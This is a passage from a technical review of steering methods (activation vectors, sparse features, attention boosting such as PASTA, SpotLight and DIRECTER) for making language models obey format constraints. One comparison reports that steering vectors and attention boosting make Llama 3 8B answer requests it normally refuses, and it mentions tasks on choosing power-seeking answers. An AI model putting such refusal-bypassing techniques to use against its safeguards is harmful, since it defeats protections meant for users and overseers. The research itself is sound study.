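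The difference between reinforcing a written instruction and substituting for it is also unusually clear with weak constant vectors. In Phi-3, the single-layer constant vector trained on outputs has no useful effect without the written instruction, with 11.6% compliance against 11.9% without steering. When the instruction is present, the same vector raises compliance from 72.5% to 78.9%. In Gemma 2 2B, the single-layer constant vector trained on activations leaves compliance at 10.6% without the instruction and raises it from 66.8% to 78.1% with it. Apparently, a vector too weak to produce a format by itself can still help when the instruction has already brought the answer close to compliance.

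With steering at all layers and training on activations, constant vectors do slightly better than PSR in three models and clearly better in Mistral. A large gain over the text alone therefore does not require token-specific strength. Without the text, however, PSR reaches 49% to 71% and the constant vectors only 13% to 37%. One possible reason is that the written instruction already acts at the right tokens, so the vector only has to strengthen an existing pattern, whereas without the text it has to create one.

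Heyman and Vandeputte measure how closely steering imitates prompting by dividing the length of the difference between the two interventions by the length of the instruction's own effect, so that an unsteered model scores 1 and a perfect imitation scores 0. For flattery in Llama 3.2 3B, all-layer PSR trained on activations came closer to the written instruction from layer 10 onwards than a differently worded flattery instruction did. The all-layer constant vectors also scored low. Single-layer vectors scored above 1 at the layer where they act, meaning that they imitated the prompt worse than no steering, but fell below 1 in later layers. Later layers thus seem able to redistribute the effect of a crude intervention among the tokens.

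### How many tokens need a push

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) varied the choice of tokens more directly, giving each token a fixed probability of receiving the steering vector regardless of its content. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering about half the tokens preserved over 95% of the reduction in toxic language from steering all of them. For inducing fear or sadness, keeping over three quarters of the effect required steering about 70% of tokens. A method can therefore skip many tokens without having learned which ones matter, and part of PSR's benefit could come from steering less often.

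The choice of tokens does matter when fewer of them are steered. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) varied which tokens were steered in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, while keeping the vector, its strength and the share of steered tokens fixed. Steering the tokens whose activations were least aligned with the goal worked better than steering random ones, most clearly when few tokens could be steered. A rule that also considered recent tokens did best at the smallest shares. These tests cover toxicity and emotion, and like PSR they support adjusting the steering to the state of the answer. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also varies the strength with context, on the grounds that a fixed value may not work on new prompts.

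Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, challenge the need to steer during most of the answer. They steer only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, in Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. This often kept much of the control provided by steering throughout and did less harm to accuracy. In two of their tasks, the model must solve a mathematics problem and give its final answer either in a box or in plain text. Early steering could still affect that format after a long stretch of reasoning.

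This is a counterexample to the idea that steering must act wherever the constraint applies. But a final answer has to meet the demand only once, whereas a ban on commas can be broken at any point in a long text. Zhu and Zhu also did not compare their method with PSR. On OLMo 3 7B, they compared it with steering strengths that faded over time or adapted to the activations. Some of these gave more control, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy.

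In Zhu and Zhu's two format tasks, the written instruction works well for getting boxed answers, but steering is better at getting plain ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers by default, so a request for plain text has to override that tendency. The language vectors of Sterz and colleagues were likewise most useful for overriding a default, in their case the tendency to answer in the language of the question. Zhu and Zhu tested the instruction and the vector only separately, so it is still unknown whether combining them would produce more plain answers than either alone.

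## Other sources for the vector: sparse features and a general direction for obeying

Most of the vectors so far come from examples of a single constraint, such as JSON or lowercase, so each new constraint needs new examples. Researchers have tried two other sources. One is a dictionary of ready-made directions, where they pick those that respond to an instruction. The other is a single direction for obeying instructions in general, which might strengthen whatever constraint the prompt contains.

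### Vectors from several sparse features

The features in the Taboo experiment come from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Each direction is a feature, and many features respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as French words or JSON code.

*SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) steered Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with such features. It tested five instructions: translate a sentence into French, English or Chinese, summarise it, or include a keyword such as "Sunday". The first four change the task itself, so only the keyword instruction is a constraint that could be added to almost any request.

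To select features, they ran the models on 800 sentences with and without each instruction, which they phrased in six ways across four languages. They varied the phrasing because a vector from a single phrasing barely worked for a reworded instruction. Let $h_{i,j}$ be the activation of feature $j$ on sentence $i$, and $h^{+}_{i,j}$ its activation when the instruction is present. The score of a feature is the share of sentences on which the instruction switches it on:

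$$C_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[h^{+}_{i,j}>0 \text{ and } h_{i,j}=0\right].$$

They then add the 15 highest-scoring features to the residual stream, each at the average strength $\mu_j$ that it has when the instruction activates it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{j}\mu_j\,\mathbf{d}_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. The steered prompt contains only the sentence, so these experiments test substitution and not reinforcement.

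GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, graded the answers. Strict accuracy counts only answers that fully follow the instruction. Loose accuracy also counts those that contain words from the instruction without carrying it out, such as "To Include Sunday in text, please provide more information." Steering came close to the written instruction on loose accuracy, but its strict accuracy was much lower. He and colleagues report over 30% across tasks, but their comparison of instruction positions gives 23% for steering, against 75% for the written instruction. Even their example of a full success is a poor translation, because the French version omits the Chinese original's statement that a soup is inedible.

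The gap between the two measures may come from steering at the last layer. No later layer can process the added vector, so apart from a final rescaling, it raises the scores of the same tokens at every step. This can produce French words or the word "translation", but the model will translate the sentence only if those first words lead it to do so. One failed answer only repeats "translation". Steering one layer earlier lowered loose accuracy from 64% to 33%, and steering at even earlier layers mostly produced repetitive text. He and colleagues conclude that the last layer is critical, but loose accuracy favours that layer because it gives credit for the kind of words that steering there promotes.

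They also conclude that an instruction consists of several concepts, because a single feature never worked. Accuracy stayed near zero with up to five features, peaked at 15 and fell towards 30. But each added feature also makes the steering vector longer. If the features were equally strong and at right angles to each other, the sum of 15 would be almost four times as long as one alone, so the single feature may just have been too weak.

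### One feature against an activation difference

Jiaqing Xie found in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* that single features can work well at greater strength. Xie steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B about four fifths of the way through the network. To find candidates, Xie listed the most active features at the last input token, with and without the instruction, and kept those that appeared only with it. The best features for JSON and casing had average activations of 22 to 44 under the written instruction, and Xie steered with a strength of 200, about five to nine times as much.

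The table gives compliance in percent. The steered prompts did not contain the instruction.

| Constraint | Text only | Activation difference | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 67.1 (just the word "JSON") | 97.6 | 43.9 |
| All lowercase | 80.0 | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| All capitals | 70.1 | 65.5 | 81.6 |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 82, 90 and 87 prompts. The two kinds of vector therefore differ by three answers for lowercase, 14 for capitals and 44 for JSON. Casing is again easy to steer, even with a single feature. For JSON, the best feature did worse than adding one word to the prompt.

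The 97.6% for JSON is surprising, because Stolfo and colleagues found no layer in the same model at which their JSON vector helped without the written instruction. Xie adds twice the activation difference, about double the average push in the earlier method, which may explain part of the gap. Scoring may also contribute. Every steered answer began with "fastjson", the name of a software library, which makes the answer invalid JSON, but IFEval's loose scoring would accept it if the word had a line to itself.

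The labels a language model wrote for these features are a poor guide to their effects. The best feature for lowercase has a label about punctuation, and one that did almost as well has a label about audio production. The label of the best feature for capitals mentions rules in user agreements, which is easier to understand because these documents often print their conditions in capitals.

Single features mostly did about as well as activation differences for ten languages, but they failed for including a word. The ten most active features were nearly the same with and without the request, which Xie takes as a sign that no single direction encodes word inclusion. But the selection averages over prompts that request different words, so a feature for "fish" would be active in few of them and would not make the top ten. Candussio and colleagues avoided this problem in their Taboo experiment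 by choosing a separate feature for each forbidden word, and steering with those features had an effect.

Only the length test bears on reinforcement, because its prompts kept the written instruction. It used two sets of about 44 prompts, apparently adapted from IFEval's "at least" and "less than" limits, and asked for exactly one, two, three or four sentences. Averaged over the four targets, compliance in percent was:

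| Added to the written instruction | "At least" set | "Less than" set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.5 | 69.3 |
| Activation difference | 63.4 | 71.6 |
| Feature 2967 | 62.2 | 74.4 |
| Feature 9214 | 62.2 | 67.6 |
| Feature 1377 | 63.4 | 67.0 |
| Feature 7056 | 60.5 | 66.5 |

These effects are small and inconsistent. Feature 1377 gains three points in one set and loses two in the other. The largest average gain, from feature 2967, is nine more correct answers out of 176, and this is the best result of four features. That feature's largest gain at a single target is four answers out of 44, which would not be significant in McNemar's test even if steering made no correct answers wrong. The results therefore don't show that sparse features reliably reinforce a written length limit, or that they do so better than an activation difference.

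A single feature also makes up only a small part of the corresponding activation difference. Their cosine similarity is 0.45 for JSON and about 0.50 for both casing constraints, so the feature's direction accounts for 20 to 25% of the difference's squared length. For the length constraint, the cosine similarity is 0.10 and the share is 1%. The shares for JSON and lowercase are similar, but the feature works poorly for JSON and well for lowercase, so the overlap doesn't predict which features will work.

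### A direction common to all instructions

The activation differences for all capitals and all lowercase have a cosine similarity above 0.5, although the two instructions demand opposite things. Some of this overlap may come from shared wording, since both instructions ask for a response in English and mention letters. Some may come from a state that the model enters whenever it has an instruction to obey. On this view, the vector for constraint $k$ has two parts:

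$$\mathbf{v}_k = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}_k ,$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is common to all instructions and $\mathbf{s}_k$ is specific to one. A vector containing only $\mathbf{g}$ couldn't replace a written instruction, because it wouldn't specify what to do. It could only reinforce one, as the general brevity vector helped Phi-3 stay within a limit that only the prompt stated.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a candidate for $\mathbf{g}$ while studying values such as security, achievement and tradition. For each of ten values, they computed two vectors from the models' answers to real user queries. To get the "prompted" vector, they told the model to prioritise the value, then subtracted the average activation over answers that didn't express it from the average over answers that did. They computed the "intrinsic" vector in the same way, but with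 prompts that didn't mention the value.

An answer that expresses the value obeys an instruction in the prompted case but not in the intrinsic case, so subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one should remove the value and leave the obeying. The ten resulting vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. If they were otherwise unrelated, a component shared by all ten would make up nearly half of each vector's squared length. Han and colleagues averaged the ten to get a compliance direction and tested whether it worked for instructions unrelated to values.

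In one test, the models translated English sentences into Spanish or French with a written instruction to make a certain person male or female. Steering at a strength of 8 raised compliance from 40% to 45% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 46% to 52% in Llama 3.1 8B. At a strength of 4, compliance rose by one percentage point in Qwen and fell by one in Llama.

The results on IFEval were mostly worse. Each cell shows compliance in percent with the written instruction alone, then with steering at a strength of 8:

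| Constraints | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 23.3 → 16.0 | 16.6 → 12.9 | 20.0 → 23.2 |
| Length | 36.4 → 27.3 | 30.1 → 23.1 | 33.0 → 34.7 |
| Format | 52.9 → 36.9 | 44.6 → 12.1 | 47.0 → 46.2 |
| Punctuation | 81.8 → 37.9 | 21.2 → 34.8 | 23.0 → 20.5 |
| **Overall** | 30.3 → 14.6 | 20.9 → 9.6 | 28.5 → 30.4 |

Overall compliance roughly halved in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, with most of the loss occurring by a steering strength of 4. In Qwen2.5 7B, compliance rose by 1.9 points. If the overall score covers all 541 IFEval prompts, that is a net gain of about ten compliant answers. By McNemar's test, the gain would be significant at the 1% level only if steering had made no more than two compliant answers non-compliant.

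Han and colleagues explain the results by saying that the direction makes a model use abilities it already has, such as marking gender, but can't create new ones, such as writing strict JSON. This could explain why steering didn't help, but not why it did so much harm. Llama could already follow 82% of the punctuation constraints with the text alone, and steering lowered this to 38%, so the vector must have disrupted something that worked.

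Oversteering is a likely cause. Han and colleagues had set the strength for their value vectors in Qwen2.5 7B to 4, the highest setting that lowered the score on a general knowledge test by less than five points. The same setting can steer another model much more strongly, because it multiplies a vector whose length differs between models. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, compliance with punctuation constraints rose while compliance with format constraints collapsed. Damaged text could produce this pattern, since IFEval's punctuation constraint forbids commas and broken sentences may contain fewer of them. Steering with a random vector of the same length would have shown how much of the loss came from the vector's size, but the IFEval results don't include this test.

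The unsteered scores are also oddly low. These three models followed 45 to 53% of the format instructions, while the four older models that Stolfo and colleagues tested followed 60 to 90%. The prompt layout or the scoring may have lowered these results, which makes a change of two points even harder to interpret.

### A vector meant to favour the system prompt

Another candidate for a general direction came from an attempt to make Llama 3.1 8B obey the system prompt over the user. In *Who is In Charge?*, Siqi Zeng gave the model pairs of conflicting constraints. In some cases, one constraint came from the system prompt and the other from the user. In others, both were in the user's message, which attributed one to a majority of professionals and the other to a minority. The model tended to follow the majority but often ignored the system prompt.

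Zeng hoped to transfer the majority's authority to the system prompt. The vector was the average activation on majority–minority prompts minus the average on system–user prompts, taken from layer 12 at the last prompt token. This difference contains more than authority, because the two groups of prompts also place the constraints in different positions, and only the first group mentions what most people do. As with the vectors for forbidden words, averaging can't separate features that always occur together.

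For the word-count test, the system prompt asked for fewer than five words and the user for at least 30. The question was "What is the capital of China?" These are the lengths of the five answers that the paper prints:

| Strength | Words | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | Fluent, with several landmarks |
| 5 | 48 | Fluent, with several landmarks |
| 7 | 29 | Fluent but repetitive |
| 8 | 9 | Promises a detailed answer without giving one |
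| 10 | 9 | Ungrammatical |

None of these answers obeys the system prompt. At strength 7, the answer is one word short of what the user asked for and at least 25 words longer than the system prompt allows. Above strength 7, the answers no longer address the question. A random vector of equal length also shortened the answers at high strengths.

When Zeng swapped the two demands, the vector again shortened the answers as the strength rose, although the system prompt now required at least 30 words. In a second test, the demands were about how often to use the word "like". At a strength of 8, the model used it 20 times when the system prompt required at least ten uses, and 339 times when it required fewer than two. Both answers were repetitive, and the second was nonsense.

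The vector thus changed the output in the same way whichever role had made the demand. Zeng interprets this as a general increase in instruction following. But when two constraints exclude each other, following one more often means following the other less often, so the shift can't show that the model has become more obedient. Damaged text is often short or repetitive, which would explain the results of both tests even if obedience hadn't changed. Prompts with a single constraint would be a better test, because more obedience would then mean higher compliance.

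### Why these results need not conflict

On Llama 3.1 8B, Han and colleagues report that a general vector halved compliance, while Zeng reports that one increased instruction following. These findings conflict less than they seem to. The first is a compliance rate over a benchmark, and the second is an interpretation of a few answers, most of which complied with neither side or were barely readable. Both are compatible with a vector that damages the text when applied too strongly.

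The two vectors also capture different things. The compliance direction comes from whole answers and from system prompts about values, so it may represent the adoption of a stated attitude. A model may not use the same mechanism to follow an instruction such as avoiding commas. The vector meant to favour the system prompt comes from a single token before the answer begins, and it compares prompts with two kinds of conflict. Both kinds of prompt contain instructions, so subtracting one average from the other would tend to cancel whatever they share, including a general state of having an instruction to obey.

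Different kinds of authority may not share a common direction. Zeng trained linear classifiers that predicted well, from the activations, which constraint the model would follow. But the direction that predicted obedience to the system prompt was nearly at right angles to the one that predicted obedience to a majority, so there was little reason to expect that steering along the majority direction would make the model more likely to obey the system prompt.

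A classifier's accuracy is weak evidence that its direction can steer the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) points out that a model that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another must represent the difference somewhere, so it compares its classifiers with predictions from surface features of the prompt rather than with chance. The best classifier scored 0.97, 17 points above that baseline. This shows that the activations contained information beyond those features, but not whether adding the classifier's direction would change the outcome.

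The model's ability may still limit the gains. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) argues that a model that can't do a task may have no representation of the instruction for it, or an unusual one. In that case, a general vector would have nothing to strengthen. To test this, researchers could steer a model on the close variants of IFEval prompts that Dong and colleagues wrote. If a general direction for obeying exists, steering along it should fix many failures on prompts the model passes in another version, but few on prompts it fails in every version.

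## Strengthening attention to the instruction text

Attempts to find a general direction for obeying, which would have strengthened any instruction in the prompt, mostly damaged the output. Another way to strengthen an instruction is to make the model attend more to the instruction's words. The instruction must still be in the prompt, but this method keeps details that an averaged vector loses, such as the number in "three sections", because the model attends more to every word in the phrase, including "three". It also works for any constraint without a new set of examples.

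### How attention changes

Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. For the token $i$ that the model is processing, a head computes a query vector $\mathbf{q}_i$, and for each available token $j$ it has a key vector $\mathbf{k}_j$. The score of token $j$ and the resulting attention weight are

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}},$$

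where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights sum to one. Let $\psi$ be the share that goes to the instruction's tokens. Multiplying $e^{S_{ij}}$ by a factor $M$ for those tokens changes their share to

$$\psi' = \frac{M\psi}{M\psi + 1 - \psi}.$$

Three methods differ mainly in how they set $M$ and which heads they change. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which multiplies the weights of all tokens outside the instruction by a small number $\alpha$ and rescales the total to one, only in selected heads. This is equivalent to $M = 1/\alpha$. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduced SpotLight, which sets $M = \psi_{\text{target}}/\psi$ in every head where the instruction's share of attention, $\psi$, is below the target $\psi_{\text{target}}$. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention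 of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstABoost, which adds a constant $B$ to the instruction's scores in every head, so $M = e^B$.

The table shows what each does in a head where the instruction starts with 5% of the attention:

| Method and setting | $M$ | New share |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 100 | 84% |
| PASTA, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 10 | 34% |
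| InstABoost, $B = 2$ | 7.4 | 28% |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 6 | 24% |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 2 | 9.5% |

SpotLight resembles the target projection of Stolfo and colleagues, since both intervene less as the written instruction takes effect. But SpotLight does not adjust a head once the share exceeds the target, so it never weakens an instruction that is already working. *The Safety Operator* (2026) notes as a drawback that all these methods can only amplify an instruction, so they can't weaken one whose effect is too strong.

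Increasing attention to the instruction reduces attention to the rest of the text. With PASTA at $\alpha = 0.01$, the share of attention on the question and the answer so far falls from 95% to 16% in this example. Guardieiro and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the instruction competes with the context. They show that a larger $B$ makes it harder for the context to override the instruction, but that too large a $B$ also suppresses details the answer needs.

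PASTA also takes a lot of computation to set up. To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need over a million runs per task. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports that this search takes about two hours, compared with one or two minutes for its own method of selecting heads.

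### Compared with the text alone and with vectors

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on IFEval with seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Granite 3.1 and Mistral families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They first had a language model rewrite the prompts to put the constraints in a separate list. SpotLight raised prompt-level accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points, while PASTA's effect ranged from −3 to +3 points.

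The unsteered scores are suspiciously low, though. Llama 3.1 8B passed only 42% of the prompts, while another team, discussed below, measured the same model at 73.5% on its own rewritten version of the prompts, with slightly stricter scoring. Some of SpotLight's gain may therefore come from correcting a problem with the setup.

SpotLight also reduced instruction drift, which Li and colleagues had linked to falling attention. In five-turn conversations with the instructions only at the start, average accuracy dropped by 18.2% without SpotLight and 9.3% with it. Repeating the instructions at every turn limited the drop to about 5% without steering, and adding SpotLight improved accuracy further.

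Guardieiro and colleagues compared InstABoost with steering vectors and with a written instruction alone on 15 tasks, using Llama 3 8B. They tried five kinds of vector, including difference in means. The table shows success rates in percent for three groups of tasks, with the best of the five vectors in each group:

| Tasks | Text only | Best vector | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing answers that seek power or wealth | 86.0 | 58.5 | 92.5 |
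| Expressing an emotion | 69.3 | 52.7 | 87.0 |
| Answering requests the model normally refuses | 0.0 | 66.2 | 78.1 |

In the two remaining groups, InstABoost scored one or two points below the written instruction, well within the margin of error. Its result for refused requests is also less impressive than it looks. A baseline labelled "Random", apparently a random vector, reached 82.5%, so disrupting the model may be enough to stop it from refusing.

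The researchers also measured fluency on one set of refused requests. Stronger vectors made the model answer more often but much less fluently. Boosting attention raised success by a similar amount without such a large drop in fluency. The researchers suggest that changing attention only redistributes information the model already has, while adding a vector can push the activations into states the model doesn't normally reach.

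This comparison doesn't show whether boosting attention reinforces an instruction better than a vector does. InstABoost was always used with a written instruction, but the vectors seem to have been used without one, since difference in means scored 1.5% on the power and wealth questions, where the instruction alone scored 86%. A fair test would use each method with the same instruction, ideally for constraints like those in IFEval, which these tasks don't include.

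### Accepting only plausible tokens

The strength of the boost is hard to set in advance, because the right amount may differ from token to token. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proposes DIRECTER, which tries a strong intervention at each step and weakens it if the result looks wrong when checked against the unsteered model. Heyman and Vandeputte also adjusted the strength at each token, but they trained a probe for every constraint, whereas DIRECTER needs no training.

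DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100. This multiplies their attention scores by 100 instead of adding a constant, so a score of 0.5 becomes 50 and that token takes nearly all the attention in its head. Negative scores become strongly negative, so a head with only negative scores for the instruction would give it almost no attention. Raising the factor above about 100 had little further effect on the output, so Kang and Kim control the steering strength by changing the number of steered layers.

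Before the answer begins, they rank the layers by steering one at a time and measuring how far this changes the direction of the vectors going into and out of the attention part of every layer. Layers whose steering causes the largest changes rank highest.

The model then computes the probabilities for each new token twice, once without steering and once with all layers steered. Let $p$ be the unsteered probabilities, $a$ the unsteered model's top token and $s$ the steered model's top token. DIRECTER accepts the steered result if

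$$p(s) \ge \beta\, p(a), \qquad \beta = 0.5.$$

DIRECTER accepts a steered token only if its probability under the unsteered model is at least half that of the unsteered model's top token. Otherwise, it drops the lower-ranked half of the steered layers and tries again. In a model with 32 layers, it tries steering 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1 of them, and if every attempt fails, it uses the unsteered token.

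Suppose the prompt says "Do not use any commas" and the model has written "You will need flour". Without steering, it gives a comma a probability of 0.48, "and" 0.30, "plus" 0.12 and "Do" 0.001. The threshold is half of 0.48, or 0.24. In this invented example, the attempts go as follows:

| Layers steered | Top token with steering | Probability without steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | "Do" | 0.001 | Rejected |
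| 16 | "plus" | 0.12 | Rejected |
| 8 | "and" | 0.30 | Accepted |

Steering all layers makes the model attend so strongly to the instruction that it starts to copy the instruction's text. When eight layers are steered, the model picks a word that avoids the comma and fits the sentence.

DIRECTER can often save time by skipping these attempts. If the second most likely token has less than half the probability of the first, no other token can pass the check, so the model keeps its first choice. Kang and Kim report about 16% lower throughput than without steering, and the ranking also delays the first token by about a second.

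### The cost to the task

Kang and Kim ran their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They rewrote the IFEval prompts to separate the constraints from the task, which hardly changed the score without steering (74.4% before, 73.5% after). To measure the side effects of steering, they combined grade-school arithmetic problems with an instruction to answer in JSON, with one field for the working and one for the final number. They scored the format and the final number separately, and steered only the tokens of the format instruction.

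The table gives prompt-level accuracy on IFEval and the two arithmetic scores, all in percent:

| Method | IFEval | JSON format | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Text with worked examples | 74.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA | 66.7 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, tuned | 76.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, tuned | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

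PASTA and SpotLight produce almost perfect JSON at their default settings, but more than half the final numbers are wrong. This is probably because strengthening attention to the JSON instruction leaves too little attention for the problem and the model's own working. DIRECTER and the worked examples reach the same format accuracy with about 87% of the numbers correct, so writing in JSON isn't itself the cause.

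Zhang and colleagues had already found this pattern in 2023. They asked GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter base model, to read a biography and return the person's occupation in JSON. PASTA raised the share of valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share of answers that were both valid JSON and named the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. In LLaMA-7B, both rates rose when the search for heads had included this task. When the search had left the task out, valid JSON rose from 60.0% to 88.2%, but valid and correct answers fell from 54.9% to 49.1%.

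The tuned versions use weaker steering, with $\alpha = 0.1$ instead of 0.01 for PASTA and a target of 0.1 instead of 0.3 for SpotLight. Kang and Kim tried several strengths on IFEval, kept the best, and used the same settings for the arithmetic. With this tuning, both methods beat the text alone on IFEval, though these scores are somewhat optimistic because they chose the settings on the same test. PASTA still loses 20 points on the arithmetic, and SpotLight loses 4.

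For SpotLight, the tuned version is the fairer comparison. Kang and Kim describe 0.3 as the recommended target, but Venkateswaran and Contractor use 0.1 for every model and task. They also found that IFEval scores barely depended on the target, which conflicts with the fall from 76.3% to 59.7% in the table. No official code was available, so Kang and Kim wrote their own version of SpotLight, which may differ from the original. PASTA was also at a disadvantage, because Kang and Kim chose its heads using only ten or eleven examples per benchmark.

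DIRECTER's gain of 5.3 points on IFEval is a net gain of about 29 of the 541 prompts. By an exact McNemar test, this gain would be significant at the 1% level unless steering made more than about 44 previously correct answers wrong. DIRECTER's lead over tuned PASTA is only about 12 prompts, which would be significant at that level only if PASTA got three or fewer prompts right that DIRECTER got wrong. Kang and Kim don't report either count.

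DIRECTER adds 4.3 points to the average of the prompt-level and instruction-level scores in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.3 in Llama 3.2 1B and 1.9 to 3.2 in the 3B, 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models. Tuned SpotLight does slightly better than DIRECTER in the 7B model, and worked examples do slightly better in the 3B model. Worked examples also match DIRECTER on the arithmetic, without access to the model's internals.

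Some of the gain may not depend on the instruction. When Kang and Kim scaled the keys of random prompt tokens instead of the instruction's tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's average IFEval score still rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. Scaling the keys of the instruction's tokens raised it to 81.8%. They also don't report scores by constraint, so it is unclear whether DIRECTER helps more with arguments such as "three sections", where it should have the clearest advantage over a vector.

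DIRECTER doesn't seem to make the writing worse. GPT-4o mini rated the text quality of IFEval answers at 4.40 out of 5 with DIRECTER and 4.39 without it, and judged that 91.7% of the steered answers completed the task, compared with 84.8% of the unsteered ones. Human raters saw a smaller gain in task success on 50 prompts, from 84.0% to 85.9%, and gave both sets of answers the same quality score.

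All these methods require identifying which words are the instruction. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) proposes that the model select the text to emphasise. When Kang and Kim tried this on the original IFEval prompts, where the constraints are mixed in with the task, DIRECTER's gain fell to 2.2 points. In one failure, the task was to write a letter in lowercase telling a friend to vote, and the model selected "ask them to go and vote" as the instruction instead of "in all lowercase letters".

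### What the plausibility check prevents

The check seems to account for much of DIRECTER's advantage. Without it, steering one or two layers throughout the answer helped slightly, but steering more layers sharply reduced accuracy. Kang and Kim also added the check to PASTA and SpotLight at their default strengths. When the check rejected a token, PASTA raised $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1 (no steering), while SpotLight lowered its target to zero in steps of 0.1. Both methods improved substantially on IFEval, though DIRECTER remained ahead.

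The check catches errors like the one PASTA made on a request for a blog post about public transport. The model was supposed to repeat the request word for word before answering, but it copied the wrong sentence, "First repeat the sentence above word for word without change." With the check, the model repeated the request and wrote the post.

But the check can also block a correction. With $\beta = 0.5$, DIRECTER can't replace a token whose unsteered probability is above two thirds, because every other token then has less than one third. In general, the limit is

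$$p(a) > \frac{1}{1+\beta}.$$

If the comma in the earlier example had a probability of 0.70, the model would write it and break the constraint, no matter how strongly the steering favoured "and".

Models may often violate instructions with high confidence. In the cases Rana examined where a model used a word it had been told to avoid, that word still had an average probability of 0.86. DIRECTER would usually leave such a word in place, although it could sometimes help by changing the sentence before the word came up. Lapses in casing may be similar, because a model that has slipped into lowercase will probably continue with high confidence.

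Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 relaxes the limit, allowing DIRECTER to replace tokens with probabilities up to 0.77. This change raised the average IFEval score of Qwen2.5 7B from 74.4% to 76.1%, but lowered that of the 3B model from 67.1% to 65.9%. So a $\beta$ of 0.5 may be too strict for some models, but lowering it doesn't help all of them.

The same check could limit the damage from a steering vector by rejecting a token and retrying with a smaller strength $c$. This might stop a vector for titles from producing strings like "<<<", though Kang and Kim didn't test it. Using the check this way would make sense only with the instruction in the prompt. Without the instruction, the unsteered model would give the opening bracket of a JSON answer a low probability, and the check would reject the token the vector is supposed to produce.

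## Several constraints at once

Boosting attention to a list of instructions strengthens every item on the list. A steering vector usually handles one constraint, so an answer that must be short, in lowercase and free of a certain word needs three vectors, which may interfere with each other. Much of the detailed evidence on joint steering concerns tones and writing styles, which a language model has to judge. There is less evidence on constraints that a program can check, and it comes from steering two constraints at a time.

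### Two pairs of constraints in Phi-3

Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini towards two constraints at a time. In one experiment, they combined the format vectors with the brevity vector. In the other, they added the lowercase vector and subtracted the inclusion vector for a forbidden word. They applied each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. Compliance with both constraints rose in both experiments. They plot these gains without listing the numbers, and they don't make clear whether the prompts also contained the written constraints.

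The written constraints would also have changed the order of the vectors. In Phi-3, the best layer for the lowercase vector is 18 without them and 30 with them, which moves it from before the exclusion vector, at layer 28, to after it. The order could matter because the target-projection rule for format compensates for any push against the lowercase direction from an earlier vector, but not from a later one.

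Some answers in the first experiment probably received only one vector, because the layer search found no useful layer in Phi-3 for several format constraints.

A gain on each constraint doesn't guarantee that more answers meet both. If a share $p$ of the answers meets one constraint and a share $q$ meets the other, the share that meets both lies between

$$\max(0,\;p+q-1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(p,q).$$

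Suppose steering raises the share of answers that meet each of two constraints from 60% to 70%. The share that meets both could still fall, in the worst case from 60% to 40%. Such a fall is unlikely, but ruling it out requires counting the answers that meet both constraints.

Constraints can also affect each other through the text, even if their vectors don't interact. A short answer has fewer places for a comma, so the brevity vector could improve compliance with "no commas" by itself. It would make other constraints harder to meet, such as an IFEval instruction to include at least 15 highlighted sections. Stolfo and colleagues expect problems when instructions conflict, but they didn't test a pair like this.

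### How overlapping vectors add up

Two vectors added at the same layer help or hinder each other depending on the angle between them. Let $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$ have length one and cosine similarity $\rho$. Their sum moves the activation along the first direction by

$$(\mathbf{u}_1+\mathbf{u}_2)\cdot\mathbf{u}_1 = 1+\rho,$$

and by the same amount along the second.

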